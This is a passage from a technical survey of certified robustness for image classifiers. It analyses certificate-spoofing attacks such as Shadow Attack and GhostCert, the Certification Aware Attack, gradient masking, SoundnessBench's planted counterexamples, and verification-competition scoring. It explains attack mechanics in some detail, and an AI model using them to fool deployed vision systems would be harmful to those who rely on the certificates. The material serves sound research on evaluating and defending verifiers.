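The other target was CROWN-IBP, a method of training networks so that bound propagation can certify them. During training, the program computes bounds on the network's outputs over the region around each training image. It adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, part of which falls as the lower bounds on the correct label's margins over the other classes rise. Ghiasi and colleagues used this part of the loss as their surrogate, but they replaced the correct label with a wrong one and adjusted the image instead of the weights. The verifier certifies the wrong label when the lower bounds on all its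 margins are positive.

The small network shows how this differs from an ordinary attack. Suppose each coordinate can move by 0.3 and the attacker wants a certificate for A. Interval bounds put the score of A at no less than 1.5(x₁ − 0.3) and the score of B at no more than x₂ + 0.3. The lower bound on the A–B margin is therefore

1.5x₁ − x₂ − 0.75.

At the original input, (1.4, 2.4), the bound is −1.05. Its gradient is (1.5, −1), so the attacker increases x₁ and decreases x₂. The label changes to A just after (1.54, 2.31). An ordinary attack would stop there, but the bound is still about −0.75, so the verifier does not certify the label. The spoofing attack continues to about (1.89, 2.08), where the bound becomes positive.

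Ghiasi and colleagues attacked 34 pretrained CIFAR-10 networks, half trained for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and half for 8/255. They counted an error on a natural image when the network gave the wrong label or the verifier did not certify the right label. They counted an error on an attacked image when the network still gave the right label or the verifier did not certify the wrong label. A low error on attacked images therefore means a successful attack. The table gives the mean error for each group, with the range across networks in brackets.

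| Radius | Networks | Error on natural images | Error on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 57.55% (52.46–60.67) | 53.89% (45.90–65.74) |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 53.90% (52.52–56.05) | 49.77% (46.21–51.79) |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 72.15% (71.28–73.66) | 66.94% (63.43–71.02) |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 71.17% (70.79–72.29) | 67.32% (64.04–71.16) |

In all four groups, the verifier certified wrong labels for attacked images more often than it certified right labels for natural ones. The comparison favours the attacker, who can choose among nine wrong labels, while a natural image has only one right label. Ghiasi and colleagues don't say whether they left out images that a network already mislabelled, some of which would have needed no attack.

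They write that at 2/255 the attacked images received certificates "roughly 15% of the time", with an attack error below 85%, but the table implies 46% for the small networks and 50% for the large ones. They do not explain the difference.

Replacing the surrogate with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, while keeping the same penalties, raised the attack errors by about 50%. This would reduce the share of successful spoofs at 2/255 to about 19% for the small networks and 25% for the large ones, and at 8/255 almost none would succeed.

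### GhostCert: changing only the parts that matter

Shadow Attack often needs very large perturbations. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2025) introduces GhostCert, an attack designed to spoof smoothing certificates with smaller perturbations. It sets a hard limit on the perturbation's length and changes only selected parts of the image.

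To choose those parts, GhostCert first makes a saliency map S, which gives each pixel a value from 0 to 1 for its influence on the model's prediction. For convolutional networks it uses GradCAM, a method based on gradients, and for transformers it uses the model's attention weights. A separate segmentation model then divides the image into regions that follow the outlines of objects. GhostCert scores each region M by

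score(M) = (total saliency inside M) / (number of pixels in M + total saliency of the image).

The formula favours regions with high saliency for their size. GhostCert combines the five highest-scoring regions into a mask and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. A perturbation that ends at the edge of an object should be less conspicuous than one that cuts across it.

GhostCert then takes gradient steps on the cross-entropy loss for noisy copies of the image. As printed, the algorithm rescales the perturbation to the maximum length ε after each step, even when it is shorter, and then removes everything outside the mask. With the listed step size of 0.0001, each later step would barely change the perturbation's direction, so the first gradient would largely determine it unless the search ran for tens of thousands of steps. The released code may work differently.

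#### Two measures of success

Vo and colleagues attacked 100 correctly labelled and certified ImageNet images for each combination of model and noise level, with limits on δ from 2 to 10. In the targeted attacks, they chose one wrong label per image and counted a success only if the certifier certified that label, so a high success rate in these attacks is direct evidence of spoofing.

The untargeted results are harder to interpret. Vo and colleagues describe an untargeted success as a misclassification in the main text, but the formula in their appendix counts every image that doesn't receive a certificate for its original label, which may include abstentions. They attribute this definition to Shadow Attack, although Ghiasi and colleagues' attack error for CROWN-IBP counts a missing certificate as a failed attack.

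The untargeted search could easily produce abstentions, because it pushes the noisy copies away from the correct label without pushing them towards any particular wrong one. Vo and colleagues certified with 1,000 noisy copies and a failure probability of 0.001, so one label needs about 550 votes for the certifier to issue a certificate. If the votes split between several wrong labels and none gets that many, the certifier abstains.

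Vo and colleagues report abstentions separately for the targeted attacks on a single network. At σ = 0.5, the classifier abstained on 84% of GhostCert's images with a limit of 2 and on 45% with a limit of 10. At σ = 0.25, it abstained on between 2% and 20%. The untargeted figures for σ = 0.25 are therefore more likely to represent spoofed certificates than those for σ = 0.5. Forcing a system to abstain can itself be harmful, and they treat it as a denial-of-service attack, but it leaves the user with no certificate to trust.

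#### Results on three defences

On a single smoothed network, GhostCert had a higher success rate than Shadow Attack at all three noise levels, in both targeted and untargeted attacks. It also beat a version of Shadow Attack that Vo and colleagues modified to meet the same length limits. In the untargeted attacks, its spoofed radii were close to or above the average radius of the original images.

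The next defence was an ensemble that averages the scores of three networks before smoothing. At σ = 0.25, GhostCert's targeted attacks succeeded on more than 80% of images, compared with just over 20% for the two versions of Shadow Attack. The untargeted rates were about 100% for GhostCert and 40% for Shadow Attack. GhostCert was less successful at higher noise levels. In a small test on 20 images at σ = 0.5, its untargeted rate was 35% at a limit of 2 and 90% at a limit of 10, while its targeted rates were 0% and 30%. The gap between untargeted and targeted rates may come partly from abstentions and partly because an untargeted attack can end up with any wrong label.

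The mask tests used the same 20 images. At a limit of 10, replacing the salient regions with random ones reduced the targeted success rate from 30% to 0% and the untargeted rate from 90% to 45%. A mask of random pixels matched the 90% untargeted rate but reached only 5% in targeted attacks. These figures are rough, since each image accounts for five percentage points. The tests did not include an attack on the whole image, which would show how much the mask lowers the success rate.

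DensePure, the strongest defence in the study, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before a large image classifier labels it. At σ = 0.25, GhostCert's success rate rose from 30% to 100% as the limit increased, while the Shadow Attack variants reached between 30% and 65%. GhostCert's spoofed radii were similar to Shadow Attack's or slightly smaller. All these attacks were untargeted, so it is unclear how many successes produced a certificate for a wrong label.

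#### Whether people notice

Vo and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk pairs of successful images, one from each attack, and asked which looked more natural. At limits of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, workers chose GhostCert's image 74%, 69%, 58%, 60% and 62% of the time. Each worker saw ten pairs, including one to check for random answers. There were nearly 50 valid participants at the lowest and highest limits.

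The study supports the claim that GhostCert's changes look more natural than Shadow Attack's, especially when the changes are small. But the workers did not compare attacked images with unaltered ones, so their votes do not establish that either attack is imperceptible. Ghiasi and colleagues offer only example images as evidence of imperceptibility.

### The largest radius that smoothing can report

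Vo and colleagues illustrate GhostCert with two photographs that had certified radii of 0.40 and 0.58. After perturbations of length 4 and 6, the certifier gave both a radius of 1.23 for the wrong label. The radii match because 1.23 is the largest the certifier could return.

Cohen and colleagues derived this ceiling. Suppose all n noisy copies get the same label. The true share of votes for that label may still be slightly below 1, because a rare dissenting vote might not appear in the sample. If the true share were p, the chance of n unanimous votes would be pⁿ. The certifier therefore uses the value of p for which this chance equals the failure probability α, which is α^(1/n). The resulting radius is

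R = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.001, the lower bound on the share is 0.9931 and the ceiling is 2.46σ, which is 0.62 at σ = 0.25, 1.23 at σ = 0.5 and 2.46 at σ = 1. The two examples are therefore consistent with a unanimous vote at σ = 0.5. With the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used, the ceiling would be 3.81σ, or 1.91 at σ = 0.5, an increase of 55% for a hundred times as much computation.

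The ceiling makes differences between strong attacks hard to interpret. For the first photograph, Shadow Attack obtained a radius of 1.14 with a perturbation of length 13.28. Under the same settings, that radius corresponds to 998 votes out of 1,000, so the gap between 1.14 and 1.23 comes from the votes of two noisy copies. For the second photograph, both attacks reached 1.23. GhostCert's main advantage in these examples is that its perturbations were less than half as long as Shadow Attack's.

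Shadow Attack's results may include a similar effect. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.12, the spoofed radii averaged 0.22, with a standard deviation of only 0.005, which suggests that nearly all of them had reached a ceiling. Using about 200 noisy copies with α = 0.001 would give that ceiling, but Ghiasi and colleagues do not state how many copies they used for certification.

Accepting only large radii doesn't block a spoofed image whose radius reaches the ceiling, because any threshold that rejected it would reject every genuine image too. Unlike the rounding attacks on smoothing, a successful spoof doesn't depend on a poorly sampled vote, and sampling more copies would usually strengthen the certificate for the wrong label.

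### What a certificate is for

Ghiasi et al. and Vo et al. both state that their spoofed certificates are technically correct. The dispute is over what a user may conclude from a certificate. Vo et al. advise caution in treating a certificate as a sign that the label is right.

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, because practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes and the word "guaranteed" leads users to expect more than a certificate provides. It also describes a paradox of "detection without distinction". The earlier *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies how attackers can use certified radii to find smaller perturbations, but it also explains the problem behind this paradox. A certifier can certify both clean and attacked images, so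 it cannot tell them apart, and practical attacks exist outside the certified region.

Mangal and colleagues give the best general reply, which is that certification has several uses. Developers use it during training to produce more stable models, and after training to measure certified accuracy. Spoofing affects neither use, because both involve genuine images. Certified accuracy is also a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within ε, including attacks nobody has invented yet, which no test with a fixed set of attacks can provide.

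The conflict is over the remaining use, in which a deployed system runs the certifier on each new input. For this use, Mangal and colleagues rely on their theorem that an input which passes the check is not an adversarial example. The theorem does not cover Shadow Attack and GhostCert, because they move the image by more than ε. Even when an attacker stays within ε, the theorem shows only that the attack did not change the model's label, and the model may have mislabelled the original too.

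How much a spoofed certificate matters depends on how the system uses it. Mangal and colleagues suggest rejecting uncertified inputs or sending them to a person. If certified inputs skip human review, a spoofed certificate helps the attacker avoid the person who might have noticed the error. If the system treats certified and uncertified inputs alike, spoofing gives the attacker nothing more than an ordinary misclassification would.

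The check still makes an attack harder. Without it, the attacker only needs to cross the decision boundary. If the system requires a radius of r, the attacker must move the input by at least R₁ + r, by the inequality at the start of this section. All 20 of GhostCert's targeted attacks on the ensemble at σ = 0.5 and a limit of 2 failed, which is consistent with this added difficulty. But the examples at lengths of 4 and 6 suggest that an attacker can often move the input far enough without making the image look strange.

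Critics could ask certifiers to tell attacked images from clean ones, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows how hard this is. Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector that works against all attacks up to a distance ε can build a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, although running it may take an impractical amount of computation. A reliable detector for perturbations of length 4 would therefore imply a classifier with similar robustness at a radius of 2, where Cohen and colleagues certified only 19% of ImageNet images. Tramèr applied the argument to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied robustness far beyond the state of the art. The result does not rule out detectors for particular attacks, such as one trained to recognise Shadow Attack's smooth shading, but an attacker who knew about such a detector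 could try to evade it.

Another response to spoofing is to certify a larger region that includes the attacker's changes. But a larger region can also include images whose correct label is different. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They attacked a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, altering digits within that radius so that people would read them differently. The model agreed with people on 60% of the images from an automated attack and on only 12% of those that the researchers altered by hand. The certificates were true, but they guaranteed that the model would keep the old label after the right answer had changed. At a radius of 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

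This experiment also shows a limit of Mangal and colleagues' theorem about certified accuracy. The theorem assumes that the true label stays the same everywhere within ε, which is reasonable at small radii but false for many MNIST images at 0.4. A single distance can therefore exclude a harmless change in lighting while allowing changes that alter a digit's true label.

Ideally, a certificate would cover every change that leaves an image's meaning intact. Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can specify such a set formally. A second model could judge whether two images mean the same thing, but an attacker might fool both models at once. Tramèr and colleagues make this objection mathematically, by proving that constructing a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as the classification task. Mangal and colleagues therefore defend ℓp robustness as a minimum requirement and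 a basis for broader guarantees. Researchers have already extended it to rotations by limiting the angle instead of the change in each pixel. An extension to uniform brightening would block the simplest spoofs, but Shadow Attack can change each pixel differently.

A certificate for a deployed system is more convincing when the attacker really cannot exceed its limit. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) study attackers who can change the pixels inside one small square however they like, as with a sticker on a road sign. Their certifier hides parts of the image behind masks and checks whether the label changes. The masks are large and numerous enough that, wherever the patch is, at least one covers it. If earlier masking certifiers could certify a clean image, they could not certify an attacked version of it, because the mask that hid the patch restored the original label and the predictions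 under different masks no longer agreed. Zhou and colleagues solved this by applying more masks and using different tests for clean and patched images. They report a certified accuracy of 35.1% on attacked ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide.

Their guarantee follows from the same reasoning as Mangal and colleagues' theorem. If the input is either clean or an image with one permitted patch, the certificate covers the clean original, which therefore has the same label as the input. Shadow Attack would fall outside this guarantee because it alters the whole image. An attacker who can only put a sticker on a sign cannot carry out that attack. Access to the image file would let an attacker ignore both the patch limit and an ℓp radius.

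## Comparing what certifiers promise with what attacks find

Most studies of certified models report a certified accuracy and an empirical robust accuracy rather than trying to refute particular certificates. If the certifier is sound, the true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. The gap between them depends on both how cautious the certifier is and how strong the attack is, and false certificates make it smaller, so the gap alone is not a reliable measure of the certifier's caution.

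### What the gap consists of

A loose certifier misses some robust inputs, which lowers certified accuracy. A weak attack leaves some fragile inputs unbroken, which raises empirical robust accuracy. An unsound certifier does the opposite of both: it certifies fragile inputs, so certified accuracy rises and the gap narrows. If we count only inputs that the model labels correctly,

gap = (robust inputs without a certificate) + (fragile inputs that survive the attack) − (false certificates).

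A small gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack may therefore mean that the certifier is tight and the attack strong, or that false certificates have raised the certified accuracy. The error is obvious when the gap becomes negative, as with the 98.42% certified accuracy that Tobler and colleagues refuted by attack, but in milder cases the averages look normal.

Suppose a model labels ten images correctly. A certifier certifies six of them, and an attack fails on seven.

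| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 5 | 1 |
| Not certified | 2 | 2 |

Certified accuracy is 60% and empirical robust accuracy is 70%, which is consistent with a sound certifier. Yet one image has both a certificate and an adversarial example within the certified radius, which proves that the certifier is unsound. Two images without certificates survived the attack. If one is robust and the other is fragile, the gap of one image between the two figures equals one robust image the certifier missed, plus one fragile image the attack missed, minus one false certificate (1 + 1 − 1).

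Counting the refuted certificates requires an image-by-image comparison, because the percentages alone give only a range. The attack broke three images, and the certifier could have certified anywhere from none to all three of them. In general, if the certifier certifies C of N correctly labelled images and S survive the attack, the number of refuted certificates is at least C − S (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of C and N − S.

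### Gaps measured on a single model

Tobler and colleagues found a narrow gap on their MNIST classifier. At a Euclidean radius of 0.3, their certifier accepted 95.74% of the 10,000 test images. They then attacked the same images with PGD and two related methods: the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step, and the momentum method, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next. Under all three attacks, 97.46% of the images kept their class, 1.72 percentage points more than the certifier accepted. Both figures count images whether or not the classifier labelled them correctly. If all the certificates are true, 172 images were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

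For their CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy on unaltered images gives a rougher limit on the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The network labels 57.7% of the test images correctly, and its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141 is 35.95%. No attack can raise accuracy, so the gap is at most 21.75 points.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) gives certified and empirical accuracy for five CIFAR-10 networks under the ℓ∞ distance. Ladner and colleagues give newer figures in their report on the 2026 verification competition, for which Konstantin Kaulen trained four CIFAR-10 networks and ran the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Adding the share of timeouts to certified accuracy gives an upper limit on true robust accuracy, assuming that the verifier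 refuted robustness for all remaining images.

| Network | ℓ∞ radius | Certified accuracy | Upper figure | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAPS (2025) | 2/255 | 62.7% | 65.9% | 3.2 |
| SABR (2025) | 2/255 | 62.6% | 65.8% | 3.2 |
| CNN-7 (2026) | 2/255 | 66.04% | 72.62% | 6.58 |
| Wide CNN-7 (2026) | 2/255 | 60.28% | 74.61% | 14.33 |
| IBP (2025) | 8/255 | 35.3% | 35.4% | 0.1 |
| TAPS (2025) | 8/255 | 34.6% | 34.8% | 0.2 |
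| SABR (2025) | 8/255 | 35.3% | 35.7% | 0.4 |
| CNN-7 (2026) | 8/255 | 35.49% | 36.83% | 1.34 |
| Wide CNN-7 (2026) | 8/255 | 34.60% | 35.92% | 1.32 |

At a radius of 8/255, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack has almost closed, but these networks label only 49% to 58% of unaltered images correctly. Training for such a large radius favours networks that are easy to bound over networks that are accurate. At 2/255, accuracy on unaltered images is about 80% to 85%, and the gap is wider.

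The wide network at 2/255 shows how much certified accuracy can depend on computing time. Its certified accuracy is almost six points below the narrower network's, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, so either network may be more robust. Its 1,433 timeouts alone took more than 16 days of running time.

### When the distances do not match

The 2025 paper's own network, BRONet, has a certified accuracy of 70.6% and an empirical robust accuracy of 68.8%. This looks like proof of false certificates, but the first figure is for a Euclidean radius of 36/255 and the second is for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing each of them by 2/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of

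(2/255) · √3072 ≈ 111/255,

about three times the certified radius. The attack could therefore break an image without contradicting its certificate.

A fair comparison would need certificates at a Euclidean radius of 111/255, since a ball of that size contains every image the ℓ∞ attacker can reach. BRONet's certified accuracy is 42.5% at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255, so its Euclidean certificates guarantee at most 42.5% accuracy against the ℓ∞ attacker. This is at least 26 points below the measured 68.8%, partly because the ball also contains many images the attacker cannot reach.

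### The best models of each kind

The best certified accuracy and the best empirical robust accuracy usually come from two different networks, so the difference between them also reflects the accuracy each network lost in training. Kaulen describes his networks as state of the art for certified training, and the better one reaches a certified accuracy of 35.49% at 8/255. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group trained in 2017 kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at the same radius, though a stronger attack would probably lower that figure. The ten-point difference is far larger than the gap of at most 1.34 points on Kaulen's network, so most of it comes from the accuracy a network loses when it is trained to be certifiable, not from loose certificates for his network.

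Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best certified results for Euclidean distances, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). The strongest recent Lipschitz results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which builds networks from orthogonal matrices. These matrices rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so each such layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Multiplying the constants of many layers therefore gives a much tighter bound than it does in an ordinary network.

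| Dataset | Euclidean radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results come from one network with 512 million weights, trained partly on synthetic images. The ImageNet results come from two separate networks with 2 billion weights each. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers had already certified 37% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, though their guarantee holds only with high probability.

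Hu and colleagues measured certified accuracy but not accuracy under attack, so the gap between the two is unknown for these networks. Accuracy on unaltered images again gives a crude upper limit. If the certificates are true, robust accuracy on ImageNet is between 41.2% and 57.0% at a radius of 36/255 and between 22.4% and 41.0% at a radius of 1. An attack would narrow these ranges and also test the certificates. That test would be worthwhile because Hu and colleagues trained the networks in bfloat16, a format with only eight significant binary digits, and rounding errors are large if the deployed network uses it too.

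### Using certificates to guide the attack

An attack can also measure how loose a certificate is for each image, by finding the closest adversarial example it can and comparing its distance from the image with the certified radius. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen and colleagues use the certificates to make this search faster. If an input has a certified radius r, their Certification Aware Attack doesn't search within r of it, because the certificate rules out adversarial examples there.

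The attack has two stages. In the first, it lowers the difference between the expected vote shares of the two leading classes, E₀ and E₁. From the current input xᵢ, which has a certified radius rᵢ, it moves to

xᵢ₊₁ = Π( xᵢ − (1 + δ) · rᵢ · g / ‖g‖ ),

where g is the gradient of |E₀ − E₁| and δ is a small positive number. The step always ends just outside the certified region. The full version remembers the certified regions of all earlier inputs and uses binary search to find the shortest step that leaves every one of them. It also sets a minimum and a maximum step size.

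The second stage starts once the class has changed. The altered input also has a certified radius, and every input within that radius gets the same wrong label. The attacker can therefore move straight back towards the original image by slightly less than the radius and still have an adversarial example. Repeating this step shrinks the perturbation further.

On the small network from the first section, the attack starts at (2, 2) and crosses the boundary in 4 steps, while an attack with a fixed step of 0.02 would need 28. The Lipschitz test certifies the label A at (2, 2) up to a radius of 0.4, and the true distance to the boundary is about 0.555. With δ = 0.1 and a minimum step of 0.02, the attack moves 0.44, then 0.091, then 0.02 twice, reaching a distance of 0.571, where the label is B. The certified radius there is about 0.012. Stepping back by 90% of that radius reduces the distance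 to 0.560, and repeating this from the new point reduces it to 0.557.

Cullen and colleagues require the final input to have a certified radius above zero, because a system might flag an input exactly on the boundary. Each successful attack therefore also produces a spoofed certificate, usually with a small radius.

#### How much closer it gets

Cullen and colleagues report that the Certification Aware Attack produced the smallest perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation norm by more than 10%. Most of the experiments used randomized smoothing. The table compares the attack with PGD, generally its closest competitor, and lists the Certification Aware Attack first in each pair.

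| Dataset | σ | Success rate | Median length | Distance beyond the certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% / 91% | 2.02 / 2.17 | 82% / 96% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% / 99% | 2.23 / 2.62 | 90% / 123% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% / 92% | 0.83 / 0.92 | 56% / 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% / 99% | 1.26 / 1.46 | 56% / 77% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% / 82% | 1.14 / 2.05 | 127% / 211% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% / 91% | 1.43 / 3.42 | 157% / 188% |

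The lengths and distances cover only successful attacks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 the success rates are similar, so the comparison is reasonably fair. On ImageNet, the new attack failed on many images where PGD succeeded, and if those were the harder ones, its median looks better than it should. But it took about 5 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with about 50 for PGD.

The last column measures how loose the certificates are. On CIFAR-10, the attack typically found an adversarial example 56% beyond the certified radius, so the nearest one lies between 1 and 1.56 times that radius. Better attacks or better certificates could narrow this range. Smoothing certificates can't avoid some looseness, because the radius has to hold even for the worst possible base classifier. On MNIST and ImageNet, the relative distance grew with the noise level. Cullen and colleagues suggest that more noise makes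 the smoothed classifier easier to attack but also its certificates looser.

#### Whether to keep certificates secret

Cullen and colleagues conclude that publishing certificates can make a model less secure. An attacker can use the radius, which users may regard as a harmless measure of confidence, to find smaller perturbations that people are less likely to notice. Hiding the radius is not enough, because anyone who knows the vote shares and the noise level can calculate it. The attack still beat competing attacks when the attacker had only an estimate of the noise level. The researchers therefore recommend releasing only the predicted class.

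Keeping certificates secret helps only against attackers who lack the model, since an attacker with white-box access can run the certifier privately. Even without access, an attacker may be able to train a substitute model and calculate certificates for that. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the value of secrecy to future work. Secrecy also prevents users from checking the certificate or using it to decide how far to rely on the label. The attack does not refute any certificate, because every adversarial example it finds lies outside the certified radius of the original image.

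They also tried the attack on a small MNIST network certified with interval bounds, where it again did better than PGD. Their argument is therefore not limited to smoothing, though there is little evidence beyond it.

### Why a failed search proves little

A common reason attacks fail on fragile images is gradient masking, where a network's gradients are zero, noisy or misleading even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

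Masking can arise from a change that has no effect on any prediction. Suppose someone multiplies the output weights of the small network by 1,000. At (2, 2), the scores change from 3, 2 and 0 to 3,000, 2,000 and 0. The cross-entropy loss for A depends on e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too small for the 32-bit format to hold, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and a PGD attack that starts at (2, 2) never moves. The boundary is still 0.555 away, and the certified radius is still 0.4 because the margins and the Lipschitz constants have both grown a thousandfold. At ε = 0.6 the certifier rejects the input and PGD fails to break it, so a study would record a possible case of looseness, even though the rejection was correct because the boundary is less than 0.6 away.

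In this example, the attacker can solve the problem by minimising the margin itself, which has a large gradient. Steps that round the input or count votes have no useful gradient, so they need a different solution. Cullen and colleagues replaced the vote in their smoothed classifiers with a differentiable approximation. They note that an attacker can also estimate gradients from random samples, attack a substitute model, or reuse adversarial examples found on another network.

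One way to test an attack is to make ε large enough to include images from other classes. An adversarial example then certainly exists, so an attack that fails to find one must be faulty. An attack that passes may still miss adversarial examples at smaller radii, because the network's gradients can be accurate everywhere and still point away from a tiny region of misclassified inputs.

### Planting counterexamples that PGD misses

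This weakness matters most when researchers use attacks to test verifiers. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported that it had verified every instance in a set based on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. No other tool could find a counterexample, but the organisers later found the result unsound and traced it to problems with an external solver.

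*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024; first titled *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*) tests verifiers without relying on other tools. The researchers trained networks that contain counterexamples only they know about, so a verifier that certifies an instance with one of these counterexamples must be wrong.

They started with random inputs and randomly gave each one of two labels. For half the inputs, they chose a secret perturbation that changes every coordinate by at least 98% of the permitted ε, so the altered input lies near a corner of the allowed region. With 25 coordinates, that region has more than 33 million corners.

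They then trained each network with two losses. The first trains the network to misclassify the secret inputs. The second is ordinary adversarial training, which uses PGD to find errors around every input and trains the network to correct them. These aims conflict, but two adjustments made the combination work.

- The first loss stops once the wrong class leads by 0.01. A larger lead would create a wider region of wrong answers, which PGD could find more easily. Without this cap, four test networks kept an average of at most 1.2 hidden counterexamples out of ten. With it, they kept between 5.8 and 10.
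- The second loss reuses the perturbations that PGD found in the last 300 rounds of training. If the network trained only on the newest ones, correcting one error would often bring back an older one. With a memory of 10 rounds or fewer, no counterexample stayed hidden.

After training, Zhou and colleagues attacked every instance with PGD, using 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, and with AutoAttack, which combines several methods. They discarded any instance where either attack found a counterexample. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. They added 260 instances without planted counterexamples, so that a developer could not pass by rejecting everything.

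In two networks examined closely, the hidden inputs were on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 from an input that the network classified correctly. In the first network, ε was 0.5, so even a PGD step of ε/100 would be about 19 times that distance. Five million gradient steps per instance had found no counterexample, although every instance had one.

#### Which verifiers failed

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, two of them with two search strategies and one in two versions. Three produced false certificates.

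| Verifier | Type of network | Hidden counterexamples wrongly verified |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Average pooling | 7 or 10 of 10, depending on the strategy |
| NeuralSAT | Average pooling | 4 or 10 of 10, depending on the strategy |
| Marabou (2023 version) | Tanh units | 10 of 10 |
| Marabou (2023 version) | Vision transformer | 19 of 20 |

These rows cover only the networks on which the verifiers failed. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no errors, but neither could analyse the vision transformers.

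The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a software library that the two programs use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces small windows of its input with their averages. The library treated each window as starting where the previous one ends. The windows in these networks were spaced differently, so the library computed bounds for a layer that differed from the one in the network, and it gave no warning. Its developers have since fixed the error. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their program interacts with a commercial solver, but they have not found the exact cause.

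The shared library also shows a weakness in checking verifiers against each other. Two tools that agree may simply contain the same mistake.

#### What a passing verifier can still get wrong

Zhou and colleagues also measured how large an error must be before their benchmark detects it. They made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT unsound by shrinking the input region and the ranges computed inside the network. On the four networks they tested, neither tool verified any planted instance until the shrinkage reached between 26% and 50%.

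This is surprising because the secret inputs lie within 2% of the edge of the region. Shrinking the region by just over 2% excludes them, so the tools were no longer checking the part that contained the planted error. They still could not certify the rest because their bounds were too loose, and this looseness hid the unsoundness. A verifier with a moderate error could therefore pass this benchmark and later issue false certificates when a new version computes tighter bounds or a user applies it to an easier network. The benchmark has little chance of detecting rounding errors, which are far smaller.

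### How the verification competition treats wrong answers

The annual competition for verifiers uses hidden counterexamples and penalizes mistakes. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, a tool earned 10 points for correctly proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, nothing for a timeout or an answer of "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. One mistake therefore cancels 15 correct answers, and guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time.

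The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools give conflicting results, the one that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it. If that input passes the organisers' exact check, every tool that verified the instance loses 150 points.

This puts the burden of proof on the attacker, so a false certificate that no competitor can refute earns the same 10 points as a true one. Two sets of instances in the competition reduce this problem.

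One benchmark is a version of SoundnessBench. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* states that every instance in the 2025 set had a counterexample, so a developer who knew this could have avoided mistakes by never reporting an instance as verified. The 2026 set had 60 instances, and several tools verified the same 14. Of the other 46, α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 and gave one wrong answer. Vibecheck found 39 and gave no wrong answers, NeuralSAT found 13 and gave eight wrong answers, and CORA found none. In the original study, most of the planted counterexamples were missed by every verifier, so either the search methods have improved or the 2026 counterexamples were easier to find. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark for the 2025 competition, so its tool's success on it is less independent than that of the other tools.

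The other set, SAT ReLU, was built so that the correct answers are known. Its author, Edoardo Manino, generated 100 logical formulas, half of which have a solution, and turned each into a small network. One part of the network computes the formula from inputs between 0 and 1, and another rejects any input that is not exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample exists only if the formula has a solution. Four tools answered all 100 instances correctly, while another, SuperSimple, gave 14 wrong answers.

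In the main track of the 2026 competition, five of the 13 tools had no wrong answers. One of the five was Vibecheck, which its developers describe as "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote much of its code from prompts. α,β-CROWN won with 3,164 correct answers, and its only wrong answer was the one on SoundnessBench. NeuralSAT had 94 wrong answers, nnenum had 58, and Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955.

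These totals include both refuted certificates and claimed violations without a valid counterexample. Agate got no credit for any counterexample, so many of its penalties may be of the second kind. The totals also leave out any false certificate that nobody refuted. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring any tool that reports a property as true to submit a proof of it.

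## Proofs and machine-checked certifiers

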